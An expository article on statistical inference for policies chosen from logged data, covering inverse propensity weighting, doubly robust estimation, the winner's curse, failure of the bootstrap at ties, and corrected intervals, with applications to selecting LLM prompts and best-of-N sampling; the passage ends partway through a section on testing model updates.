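# Confidence intervals for the value of a policy chosen from logged data

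## What is estimated when a policy is chosen from a log

Off-policy evaluation, a branch of statistics and machine learning, estimates how well a decision rule would do, using records that a different rule produced. A website may want to know whether another way of choosing advertisements would earn more, or a hospital whether another way of assigning treatments would leave its patients healthier. Testing every rule on real people costs money and can do harm, so the organisation uses records of past decisions and their outcomes. It usually scores many candidate rules on these records, keeps the best one, and reports that rule's score as the benefit to expect. Because the organisation uses the same data to choose the rule and evaluate it, the reported score is too high on average, and the usual confidence interval around it misses the true value more often than its stated error rate implies.

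### A log of six rows

A *log* is a table with one row per decision. Each row gives the *context* (what the system knew about the case), the *action* it took, the *outcome*, and ideally the *propensity*, which is the probability that the system would take that action in that context. A *policy* is a rule that maps contexts to actions. The *logging policy* is the one that chose the actions in the log. The *value* of a policy is the average outcome if it chose the actions for the whole target population.

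Evaluating a new policy from a log is difficult because the log has no outcome wherever that policy would have acted differently. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed but has no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on the others.

In an invented example, the log comes from a router, a program that sends each user's question to either a small or a large language model. The router picks the small model with probability 0.8 for short questions and 0.5 for long ones. The outcome is 1 if the user's problem was resolved and 0 otherwise. The policy being evaluated would send every short question to the small model and every long one to the large model.

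| Row | Context | Action | Outcome | Propensity | Same action as new policy? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | small | 1 | 0.8 | yes | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 |
| 2 | short | small | 0 | 0.8 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | short | large | 1 | 0.2 | no | 0 |
| 4 | long | large | 1 | 0.5 | yes | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| 5 | long | small | 0 | 0.5 | no | 0 |
| 6 | long | large | 1 | 0.5 | yes | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |

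*Inverse propensity weighting* (IPW) keeps the rows where the router's choice matches the new policy's, divides each outcome by its propensity, and averages over all six rows, which gives 5.25 / 6 = 0.875. A plain average over the four matching rows would give 0.75, but it overrepresents short questions, because the router agrees with the new policy on 80% of short questions and only half of long ones. Dividing by the propensity corrects for this. Each matching long row counts twice, once for itself and once for a long question that went to the small model.

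The method is right on average over many logs, but it can be far off on a single log. If row 2 had been a success, the estimate would have been 1.08, which is impossible for a success rate. Small propensities make this much worse, because a row with propensity 0.02 gets a weight of 50.

One could instead fit a model that predicts the outcome from context and action, and average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. Suppose such a model, fitted on other data, predicts 0.6 for short questions on the small model and 0.8 for long questions on the large one. The average over the six contexts is then 0.70. Dudík and colleagues call this the direct method. It is steady, but whatever error the model has goes straight into the answer. The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model and uses the agreeing rows to correct it:

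$$\hat V_{DR}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(x_i,\pi(x_i))+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{p_i}\,\bigl(y_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here x, a, y and p are the context, action, outcome and propensity of a row, π is the new policy, and r̂ is the model's prediction. The indicator is 1 when the row agrees with π and 0 otherwise. The nonzero corrections in the six rows are 0.5, −0.75, 0.4 and 0.4, which raise the average by 0.09 to 0.79. A row that disagrees with π contributes the model's prediction, whereas IPW counts it as zero, and with a decent model this removes much of the noise. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are accurate. If the system recorded its own propensities, a poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

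### Three assumptions

These estimates depend on conditions that *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states formally for this problem. It assumes that the rows are *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that every case comes from the same population and the chance element in one row has no bearing on another. Fifty rows from a single user violate this assumption, because fifty outcomes from one person hold less information than outcomes from fifty different people. An *adaptive log*, in which an algorithm picks later actions based on what it learned from earlier rows, also violates it.

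They also assume that there is no hidden *confounder*, meaning a factor that influences both the action and the outcome and is missing from the recorded context. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router that sends harder questions to a larger model can make that model look worse. In an invented example, the large model solves 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, while the small model solves 80% and 40%. Easy and hard questions are equally common, and the router sends nine in ten hard questions to the large model and nine in ten easy ones to the small model. The log then shows a success rate of 63% for the large model and 76% for the small one, although the large model is better on both kinds of question. If the log records difficulty, weighting within each difficulty level corrects the comparison. If it does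 not, a longer log gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. However, IPW is still unbiased without recorded difficulty if the router logged the probabilities it actually used, including any dependence on difficulty. The problem remains when an analyst has to guess the propensities afterwards, or when people made the choices.

The remaining condition, *overlap*, is that every action the new policy may take in a given context must have had a positive probability in the log. If the router never sent a long question to the large model, no weighting can recover what would have happened, and any estimate must rely on a model's extrapolation. Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues require a stronger condition, a fixed lower limit on every propensity, because tiny positive probabilities produce the enormous weights described above.

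### Intervals and the bootstrap

An estimate from one log differs from the true value by chance. Its *standard error* is the standard deviation of such estimates across many logs of the same size. For IPW, dividing the standard deviation of the table's last column by the square root of the number of rows gives a standard error of 0.41. The usual 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.08 to 1.67. Six rows are too few for a useful interval. With the same spread per row, it would take about 2,500 rows to bring the standard error down to 0.02.

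*Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true quantity. A nominal 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but this can't be checked from a single interval because coverage is a property of the procedure. Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy often needs only a lower bound. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate and should lie below the true quantity in 95% of samples.

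The *bootstrap* estimates the same sampling error by resampling. It draws six rows from the log at random with replacement, so that some rows can repeat and others can be left out, and recomputes the estimate. Rows 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 give 1.08, and rows 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 give 0.33. After a few thousand draws, the standard deviation of the results approximates the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles can serve as the ends of an interval. A variant keeps every row and gives each a random weight. The reasoning is that a resample relates to the log roughly as the log relates to the population. The bootstrap usually works well for one fixed policy and a reasonably long log.

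*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) lists two conditions that inverse propensity weighting (IPW) needs to be unbiased. The propensities must be known, and the policy must be statistically independent of the data used to evaluate it. A policy chosen by searching the log fails the second condition unless some rows were set aside for evaluation alone. Bootstrapping the chosen policy's score does not restore independence. If every resample evaluates the policy that won on the original log, the interval is much the same as it was without the bootstrap, centred on the same inflated estimate. Repeating the search inside every resample is an alternative, but it fails when two policies are equally good.

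### Which value the interval is for

After an organisation chooses a policy from a log, it could compute a confidence interval for any of several quantities. Suppose the choice is between policies A and B, with true values 0.64 and 0.62, and the current system has a known value of 0.60. The estimates from the log happen to be 0.63 for A and 0.65 for B, so the organisation picks B and reports 0.65. The true value of the chosen policy is 0.62. The *optimal value*, the highest value of any policy in the class, is 0.64. The *regret* is the difference between these two values, 0.02. The *gain* over the current system is 0.02 for B and would have been 0.04 for A, but the reported value implies a gain of 0.05.

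The value of the chosen policy is the relevant number for deciding whether to switch B on and for forecasting what will happen afterwards. *Policy Learning with the polle package* (2022) argues for this target because nobody will ever implement the true optimal policy. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) also builds its intervals for the option that performed best in the data. It points out that an interval for the true best option would indicate how good that option is, but generally not which option it is.

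The optimal value bears on an earlier decision, whether to invest in a better policy at all. In an example from Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues, a teacher wonders whether one lesson plan suits every pupil. She needs to know the optimal value over all ways of matching plans to pupils, minus the value of the best single plan. If this difference is close to zero, there is no point in building a system that tailors lessons, and she can learn this without finding the best matching rule. However, constructing a confidence interval for the optimal value is often harder than finding the rule, because the maximum is not differentiable when several actions are equally good.

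Deciding whether a new policy is worth its cost requires an estimate of its gain over a baseline. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, study the optimal value minus the value of a stated baseline. If the upper end of the confidence interval for this gain is below the cost of developing and deploying a new policy, the work is probably not worthwhile. If the lower end is far above the cost, the work is worthwhile. A cautious operator of a language model also needs to estimate a gain when choosing N in best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N answers and a scoring program picks one. Larger N raises the score, but Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, found on a set of school mathematics problems that the share of correct answers can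 peak and then fall. One of their rules picks the N with the highest lower bound on the gain over the unaided model, or N = 1 if no lower bound is positive. They widen the bounds to allow for the search over N.

The estimated gain of one policy over another often has a smaller standard error than either policy's estimated value. In the six rows, the new policy and a baseline that sends everything to the small model treat short questions identically. Rows 1 to 3 therefore cancel, including their noise, and only the long questions contribute to the difference. An organisation that reports two separate intervals and checks whether they overlap loses this extra precision.

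### Sixteen policies with nothing between them

Suppose a company tries sixteen prompts, each on a separate group of 600 users, and every prompt has a true success rate of 0.60. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, and the errors are independent. The company deploys the prompt with the highest estimate. All sixteen prompts are optimal, so the regret is zero. The value of the chosen policy and the optimal value are both 0.60, so it makes no difference which of the two is the target.

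The expected maximum of sixteen independent standard normal draws is 1.77, so the winning score averages 0.60 + 1.77 × 0.02, or about 0.635. It falls below 0.60 only if all sixteen scores do, which happens once in 65,536 experiments. The ordinary two-sided interval around the winner contains 0.60 only if the highest of the sixteen errors is below 1.96 standard errors. Each error is below that limit with probability 0.975, so the interval's coverage is 0.975 to the sixteenth power, about 67%. The coverage of the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.95 to the sixteenth power, about 44%. If 0.60 is also the known value of the current prompt, the company will announce a statistically significant gain in 56% of such experiments, even though the true gain is always zero.

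More users would not improve the coverage. With 2,400 users per prompt, the standard error would halve to 0.01 and the average overstatement to about 0.018, but the interval would also be half as wide and would still contain the true value 67% of the time.

This upward bias is the *winner's curse*. The name comes from auctions: the lowest bidder for a building contract is probably the one who most underestimated the cost. For decisions in general, Harrison and March wrote in 1984 of "postdecision surprise", the gap between what a decision maker expected from an option and what it delivered. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who consistently takes the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every single estimate is unbiased. The proof takes one line, here in the form that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s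 Curse*, gives it. Write π̂ for the chosen policy, π* for the best one, V for true value and V̂ for the estimate:

$$\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi^*)-V(\pi^*)$$

The left inequality holds because no policy in the class has a higher value than π*, and the right one holds because π̂ has the highest estimate. The last term averages zero over many logs, since π* does not depend on the log. On average, the estimate for π̂ is therefore at least as high as the value of π*, and it overstates the value of π̂ by a further amount equal to the regret.

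How much the winner's score overstates its true value depends on the number of options and how far apart their true values are. For options of equal value with independent errors, Smith and Winkler put the average overstatement at 0.56 standard errors for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes a simulation error in their original article and shows that differences between the options reduce the overstatement less than first reported. With three options spaced evenly one standard error apart, the winner is truly the best option 73% of the time, and its score is still 0.54 standard errors too high on average, compared with 0.22 in the article. The overstatement nearly vanishes at a spacing of about three standard errors.

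Sixteen prompts with unrelated errors are a simple case. When an organisation scores many policies on one shared log, the scores are positively correlated, which reduces the overstatement. But a policy class usually contains far more than sixteen policies. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, describes a decision tree in which an analyst picks the better-looking of two options in each of many groups and then averages over the groups, which is how one builds a policy that responds to context. With a hundred equally large groups, this amounts to a search over 2 to the hundredth power policies. Suppose that within each group the two options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. Choosing the higher estimate inflates every group's figure by 0.56 × 0.05, or 0.028. Averaging over the groups leaves that bias unchanged but cuts the standard error for the whole policy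 to 0.005. The reported value is then more than five standard errors too high, and an ordinary confidence interval will almost never contain the true value.

Exact ties between options are perhaps rare, but Andrews and colleagues point out that even a large log may not reveal a clear winner, because at any sample size some differences are small enough to act like ties. The problem depends on the gap between the leading options relative to the sampling error. They measured its effect in simulations based on JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for high-school dropouts at thirteen American sites. With no effect at any site, the conventional 95% interval for the best-looking site covered the true value less than 75% of the time. With site differences of the size they considered realistic, coverage was still below 82%, and the estimate for the winning site was too high in nearly nine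 out of ten simulated trials.

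## Two prompts of equal quality: where the ordinary bootstrap fails

With only two prompts, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of the error. Suppose that prompts A and B each serve 600 users of their own, that both have a true success rate of 0.60, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. Write Z₁ and Z₂ for the errors of the two estimates, measured in standard errors. In samples of this size they behave like independent standard normal draws. The winning score is then 0.60 plus 0.02 times the larger of the two. In general, for a shared true rate θ, a standard deviation σ per user and n users per prompt,

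$$\frac{\max(\hat\theta_A,\hat\theta_B)-\theta}{\sigma/\sqrt n}\;\to\;\max(Z_1,Z_2)$$

The limiting distribution has a mean of 1/√π, or 0.564 standard errors, so it is not a bell curve around zero. Smith and Winkler give the same figure for the average overstatement with two options.

The usual two-sided interval still has 95% coverage here, by a coincidence that occurs only with two options. The interval lies too high if either error exceeds 1.96, and too low only if both errors are below −1.96. The chance that at least one error exceeds 1.96 is 2.5% plus 2.5%, minus the chance that both do. By symmetry, both errors fall below −1.96 exactly as often as both exceed 1.96, so the two terms cancel and the interval misses in 5% of samples. However, it lies too high in 4.94% of samples and too low in only 0.06%. With three equal prompts, coverage falls to 93%.

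The coincidence does not hold for a one-sided lower bound. The 95% bound lies below 0.60 only if neither error exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which has probability 0.95 squared, or about 90%. The bound therefore fails about 10% of the time, nearly twice the stated 5%.

### Resampling the whole contest

An analyst may try to account for the selection by bootstrapping it too, keeping the larger of the two scores in every resample. The resampled scores vary around the observed scores, which are rarely equal even if the true rates are. If the observed scores are d standard errors apart, the resampled winning score differs from the original one by max(W₁, W₂ − d) standard errors, where W₁ and W₂ are fresh standard normal draws. This distribution is correct only if d is zero. The observed gap has a standard deviation of 1.41 standard errors in a log of any length, because adding users shrinks the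 gap in percentage points and the standard error at the same rate. The bootstrap distribution therefore never converges, and statisticians call the bootstrap *inconsistent* in this case.

The bootstrap estimates the upward bias as the average of max(W₁, W₂ − d), which is 0.56 standard errors if the observed scores are equal, 0.20 if they are one standard error apart, and 0.05 if they are two apart. But when the true rates are equal, the actual overstatement grows with the observed gap and is half that gap on average. If the scores are two standard errors apart, the winner's score is on average one standard error too high, and the bootstrap correction removes a twentieth of that.

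Averaged over many logs, the bootstrap recovers 41% of the bias. The original winner's score exceeds 0.60 by an average of 0.564 standard errors. A resampled score contains noise from both the log and the resampling, so its variance is twice that of the original score, and the resampled winner's score exceeds 0.60 by an average of √2 × 0.564, or 0.798 standard errors. The bootstrap estimates the bias as the difference, 0.234 standard errors, which is √2 − 1 times the true bias. In the example, the winning score is 1.13 percentage points too high on average, and the correction removes 0.47 points.

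An interval taken from the percentiles of the resampled winners' scores is worse than one computed without bootstrapping, because those scores include the upward bias twice. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile contains 0.60 in 88% of samples, and the 5th percentile, used as a lower bound, lies below 0.60 in only 80% of samples. A variant reflects the bootstrap distribution around the observed winning score, so that its upward shift lowers the bound. This raises the lower bound's coverage to about 91%.

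### When one prompt is slightly better

Now suppose A is truly better than B by a small gap. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) treats bias relative to the best option and bias relative to the chosen option separately. Both biases appear below in units of standard errors, assuming the estimates are independent.

| True gap | Bias relative to the best prompt | Average bootstrap estimate of that bias | Bias relative to the chosen prompt | Coverage of the usual 95% lower bound for the chosen prompt |
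|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 94% |

When the true gap between the two prompts is one standard error, the bootstrap correction for the best prompt's value happens to be about right on average. At larger gaps it removes too much. This is little use with a single log, because the analyst doesn't know the true gap.

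With 600 users per prompt, one standard error is 2 percentage points. With 5,400, a 2-point gap would be three standard errors and the problem would nearly disappear, but a gap of two thirds of a point would cause as much trouble as a 2-point gap does with 600. A *pointwise* guarantee holds only for a fixed gap as the log grows. A *uniform* guarantee holds for all gaps at once from some sample size on, which is what an analyst needs when the gap is unknown.

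### The corner in the maximum

The bootstrap fails because the maximum of the two rates is not differentiable when they are equal. If A's rate is clearly higher, a small change in it changes the maximum by the same amount. At a tie, raising A's rate by a point raises the maximum by a point, but lowering it by a point leaves the maximum unchanged because B's rate is now higher. In general, changing tied rates by h₁ and h₂ changes the maximum by max(h₁, h₂). The maximum therefore has a derivative in each direction, but because max(h₁, h₂) is not linear, it is only *directionally differentiable*.

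Fang and Santos (2014) give a general test in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*. When the underlying estimates are approximately normal, the ordinary bootstrap of a function of them is valid if and only if the function is fully differentiable at the true values. So a non-normal limit, such as max(Z₁, Z₂), means the bootstrap has failed. The result extends to whole policy classes. In their work on adaptive experiments, Whitehouse and colleagues note that choosing and scoring a policy on the same log still gives an asymptotically normal estimate if the rows are independent, the policy class is suitably limited, and only one policy is best. If several are best, the limit is the maximum of correlated normal variables, one for each best policy.

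Fang and Santos also offer a fix. The bootstrap still works for the two separate scores, so the analyst keeps those resampled errors and uses a rule to estimate the derivative of the maximum. If the observed gap between the scores exceeds a threshold, the analyst uses only the higher-scoring prompt's resampled errors. Otherwise, the analyst uses the larger of the two errors in each resample. The threshold must shrink as the log grows, but more slowly than the standard error. Alternatives include resampling fewer rows than the log holds (the m-out-of-n bootstrap) and smoothing the maximum, but each also requires a tuning choice.

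In the version that Berman and colleagues simulate, the threshold for 600 users per prompt is about 7 percentage points. A true gap of 4 points would usually count as a tie, and the correction would then be more than ten times the actual bias relative to the best prompt. For a lower bound, this error is at least on the cautious side. Fang and Santos prove that their method controls the error rate of a one-sided test near a tie for functions like the maximum, where the combined effect of two changes is never more than the sum of their separate effects.

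### What no estimator can achieve

Even a better correction can't completely remove the bias in the optimal value. Hirano and Porter (2012), in *Impossibility results for nondifferentiable functionals*, prove that if a target is not differentiable in the features of the population that generate the data, no estimator of it is locally asymptotically unbiased. "Locally" means that the estimator must be asymptotically unbiased both at the tie and at gaps of the same order as the standard error. They build on earlier results showing that *regular* estimators, whose scaled error has the same limiting distribution at all such gaps, also require a differentiable target.

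Suppose the two prompts' scores are normal with a known standard error. Then every estimator of the larger true rate is biased for some gap between the two rates. An estimator's average over repeated logs is a smooth function of the true rates, because averaging over normal noise removes every corner. The larger rate has a corner where the two rates are equal, so the estimator's average can't match it everywhere. Subtracting an estimate of the bias gives another estimator, to which the same argument applies.

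Hirano and Porter also rule out quantile-unbiased estimators, which exceed the target with exactly some chosen probability. This rules out an exact 95% lower bound for the optimal value. Their result does not rule out bounds that are valid in at least 95% of samples, or estimators that minimize the worst error near a tie.

### Intervals for the prompt that won

The value of the chosen prompt is a different kind of target because it changes from log to log with the winner. The *conditional interval* of Andrews and colleagues is an exact method for this target, and it takes the winner's identity as given. If A won and B scored 0.63, A's score can't have been below 0.63, so the relevant distribution is a normal curve without the part below 0.63. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a convenient form of the resulting test. The p-value for testing whether the winner's true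 value exceeds some number is the winner's ordinary one-sided p-value against that number divided by the runner-up's.

With scores of 0.65 and 0.63 and a baseline of 0.60, the p-values are 0.006 and 0.067. Their ratio is 0.093, so the gain is not significant at the 5% level, although the winner's own p-value is below 1%. The 95% conditional interval contains every value that, used in place of the baseline, gives a ratio between 0.025 and 0.975. The value that gives a ratio of one half, here 0.644, is an estimate that is too high in exactly half of all samples. The interval's coverage is 95% even if we count only the logs in which the same prompt wins.

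How much this guarantee widens the interval depends on how close the two scores are. If the scores are nearly equal, so are the p-values, and their ratio rules out few values. In each row of the next table, the winner scored 0.65 with a standard error of 0.02, and only the runner-up's score varies. The conventional interval is therefore 0.611 to 0.689 in every row.

| Runner-up's score | Conditional | Projection | Hybrid |
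|---|---|---|---|
| 0.648 | −0.088 to 0.671 | 0.605 to 0.695 | 0.590 to 0.672 |
| 0.630 | 0.571 to 0.689 | 0.605 to 0.695 | 0.592 to 0.690 |
| 0.570 | 0.611 to 0.689 | 0.605 to 0.695 | 0.610 to 0.690 |

A success rate can't be negative, so the lower end of the conditional interval in the top row is practically uninformative. Andrews and colleagues point out that such intervals have infinite average length over repeated logs.

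The *projection interval* uses a multiplier large enough that, in 95% of samples, the intervals for all the options contain their true values at once. It is therefore valid for whichever option wins. For independent estimates, the multiplier is 2.24 with two options, 2.8 with ten and 3.28 with fifty, instead of 1.96. The interval is this much wider even when one option is far ahead.

The *hybrid interval* limits how wide the conditional interval can get. The analyst first computes a projection interval at the 99.5% level, which for two prompts extends 3.02 standard errors to either side, then repeats the conditional calculation assuming that the true value lies inside it. For each candidate value, this assumption also cuts off any part of the normal curve more than 3.02 standard errors from that value. The hybrid interval keeps the candidates for which the winner's score is outside the extreme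 2.26% at either end of the remaining curve. This figure is below the usual 2.5% to allow for the 0.5% of samples in which the projection interval misses the true value. Coverage is at least 95% over all logs together, but not necessarily among the logs that one particular prompt wins. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid as the default unless someone has a specific reason to care about one winner alone.

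If both prompts answered the same questions, their scores are correlated and the cut-off point changes. The method then needs the covariance matrix of the scores. An ordinary bootstrap can estimate this matrix because it works for the separate means, even though it fails for the maximum. Andrews and colleagues prove that their intervals are uniformly valid in large samples, so the intervals remain valid when the prompts are nearly tied. Their proof assumes that the number of options stays fixed as the log grows.

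In the JOBSTART trial of job training, the San Jose site had by far the largest estimated effect on two years' earnings, at $6,547 against $2,093 for the runner-up. The conventional interval for San Jose runs from $3,615 to $9,479, the hybrid from $3,420 to $9,538, and the projection interval from $2,232 to $10,862. A later attempt to copy the programme at twelve other sites found an effect of −$1,135. Andrews and colleagues calculate that if the programme had worked as well there as in San Jose, the new estimate should have fallen between $2,531 and $10,529, even after the hybrid correction, so the winner's curse alone doesn't explain the poor result. The original report gave no standard errors for individual sites, so Andrews and colleagues imputed them from its other results under restrictive assumptions. Their conclusion would change only if the true standard errors were at least 1.7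 times as large as the imputed ones.

Their other application is closer to choosing a policy from a large class. In each of the fifty largest American commuting zones, they select the third of neighbourhoods with the highest estimated economic mobility, measured by the adult income rank of children from poorer families. They then estimate how much higher mobility is in the selected neighbourhoods than in those where families with housing vouchers live. The conventional estimates average 12.25 percentile points and the hybrid ones 10.27. Hybrid intervals are 3.3 points long on average, projection intervals 6.2 and conditional intervals 19.1. The hybrid interval excludes zero in all fifty zones, but the conditional interval in only 28. There are a huge number of ways to pick a third of the neighbourhoods, and the runner-up may differ from the winner by a single neighbourhood. Most policy classes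 are like this, so the conditional interval is a poor choice for them.

Splitting the log, with one half used to choose a prompt and the other to evaluate it, makes these methods unnecessary. But for two prompts, the interval extends 2.77 full-log standard errors to either side, which is wider than the projection interval, and it stays wider until there are about nine independent options. Splitting also makes choosing the worse prompt more likely. When the true gap is one full-log standard error, the probability rises from 24% with the full log to 31% with half of it. In simulations based on JOBSTART, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing on half the data lowered the average effect of the selected site by $514, or more than a quarter.

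Berman and colleagues simulated two-arm experiments with 20 to 100 participants and found that no method was best in every case. For coverage, they recommend splitting when the options are exactly tied, the hybrid for the chosen option's value when the gap is moderate, and the uncorrected interval when one option is clearly better. Prompt tests usually record yes-or-no outcomes, and with such outcomes the intervals from both splitting and the hybrid contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Normal approximations are poor in that setting, and correcting for selection doesn't improve them.

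The hybrid never quite matches the conventional interval, because it always reserves part of its error rate for the initial step. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes an alternative that adapts to the winner's lead and approaches the uncorrected interval when that lead is large. This alternative can also give informative intervals for the near-winners, which helps an organisation that may yet deploy the runner-up. The method in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a calibrated amount of random noise before picking the winner. Its conditional intervals are shorter than those of existing methods, but it occasionally chooses an option that did not have the highest score.

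## Prompt search on a reused test set: how large the overstatement is

Prompt-tuning software typically writes new candidate prompts, scores them on a small set of test questions, keeps the best one and starts again from there, usually with the same questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far the resulting scores are from the prompts' true performance.

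In Hu and Tang's main experiment, a language model from the Qwen family both answers the questions and rewrites its own instruction, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model receives the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions. A program scores each version on a set of *selection items*, which stays the same in every round, and adopts the best version if it scores higher than the current instruction. The tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 intents (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For each task, Hu and Tang held out another 600 items to measure true accuracy. They wrote down their hypotheses before the runs and ran each setting with eight random seeds.

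The table gives the averages in percentage points. "Excess" is the final score on the selection items minus accuracy on the 600 held-out items, and "true gain" is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the first instruction.

| Task and model size | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
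| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the score on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points, but true accuracy did not improve. More selection items also led to clearly better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two tasks.

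The overstatement persisted with a newer model. Hu and Tang restarted the loop with Qwen3.5-4B from an already competent instruction. In the four planned runs with 16 items, the measured gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 points on TREC and 0.0 on Banking77.

They found the same pattern in two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA rewrites an instruction after examining its failures and returns the version that scores best on a validation set. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, the validation gain on TREC was 38.8 points and the true gain was 19.2. On Banking77 the validation gain was 18.8 points and the true gain 1.2. On GSM8K the validation score rose by 6.2 points while the true score fell by 0.9. With 256 items, the validation and true gains differed by at most 3 points. These errors are in the scores GEPA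 uses for selection, but its developers measured their published gains on separate test sets.

However, a small validation set did not make GEPA's final program worse. Scoring each candidate on fewer items let GEPA try more candidates within the same budget. After 2,250 scored answers, it had collected 91 programs with 16 validation items and 9 with 256, and the true gains were similar. MIPROv2 searches a fixed list of 16 proposed instructions, so it can't add candidates in the same way. Its true gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, its programs appeared to gain 5 points on the validation set but were actually 1.6 points worse than the starting program.

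### The overstatement in a single round

Hu and Tang model one round as follows. Each new version has a true gain over the current instruction, and these gains have standard deviation s. The measured gain adds two errors. One is common to all the versions, because they face the same current instruction on the same items. The other is specific to each version and has standard deviation e. Write κ for the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four versions. On fresh items the common error averages zero, and the measured gain of the best-scoring version exceeds its true gain by an average of

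$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

If all the versions are equally good, s is zero and the formula reduces to κ times e, the result for sixteen equal prompts. Real differences between versions make the overstatement smaller.

Suppose that s is 7 points, which is typical of these runs, and that the version-specific error has a variance of 0.08 per item. With 16 items, e is 7.1 points and the winner's gain is overstated by 5.2 points. With 256 items, e is 1.8 points and the overstatement is 0.4 points. This sixteenfold increase in items divides the standard error by four and the overstatement by nearly twelve. Adding data therefore reduces the overstatement much more here than with exact ties, where the overstatement shrinks only as fast as the standard error.

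The formula describes the best version before the loop decides whether to adopt it. Adoption makes the overstatement worse when most new versions are harmful. This was the case after the first round, when only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the current instruction. If a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by one standard error, the loop adopts it only when its measurement error exceeds one standard error, and errors above that limit average 1.53 standard errors. Such rewrites, when adopted, therefore look on average about half a standard error better than the current instruction, although they are one standard error worse.

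Hu and Tang compared the overstatement predicted by the model, including this effect of adoption, with the overstatement observed for instructions adopted in the first round. They took the distribution of true gains from separate pilot runs. The model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items (9.1 observed), 3.8 with 64 (3.2 observed) and 1.3 with 256 (0.1 observed). Predictions for single settings were several points off. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the model predicted 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9. The model therefore explains the size of the average overstatement but is too crude to correct a particular score.

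In later rounds, the current instruction has itself won on the same items, so a new instruction has to beat a score already inflated by luck. With 16 items, the measured gain from each later adoption was 5.2 points too high on average, compared with 9.7 under the model for fresh items. The errors still accumulate. Relative to the first instruction's own chance error on those items, the current instruction's score was on average 7.6 points too high in rounds 1 to 3 and 13.6 points too high in rounds 11 to 20.

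Stricter rules for adoption did not lead to better instructions. Hu and Tang tried three:

- McNemar's test, which looks only at the items that the old and new instructions answer differently and requires significantly more wins than losses
- choosing a version on half of the items and adopting it only if it also wins on the other half
- a Bayesian rule that shrinks each measured gain using the pilot runs.

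On TREC with the smaller model and 16 items, eight runs using McNemar's test adopted 2 rewrites in total, compared with 22 under the simple rule, and the final instructions were 7.4 points worse. Over all settings with 16 items, the half-and-half rule ended 1.6 points below the simple rule and the Bayesian rule 2.1 points below it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Sixteen items are too few for any rule to separate small improvements from luck.

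### Testing an update on the items that chose its parent

Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use the current winner's inflated score as a safeguard. A company picks the best of several models on a panel of test items, trains the winner further, and wants to know whether the updated model is better than the winner was. The standard advice is to compare the two on new items, which takes two new answers per item. On the old panel, the company already has the winner's answers, so each item takes only one. With 256 new answers, it can therefore make 256 comparisons instead of 128.

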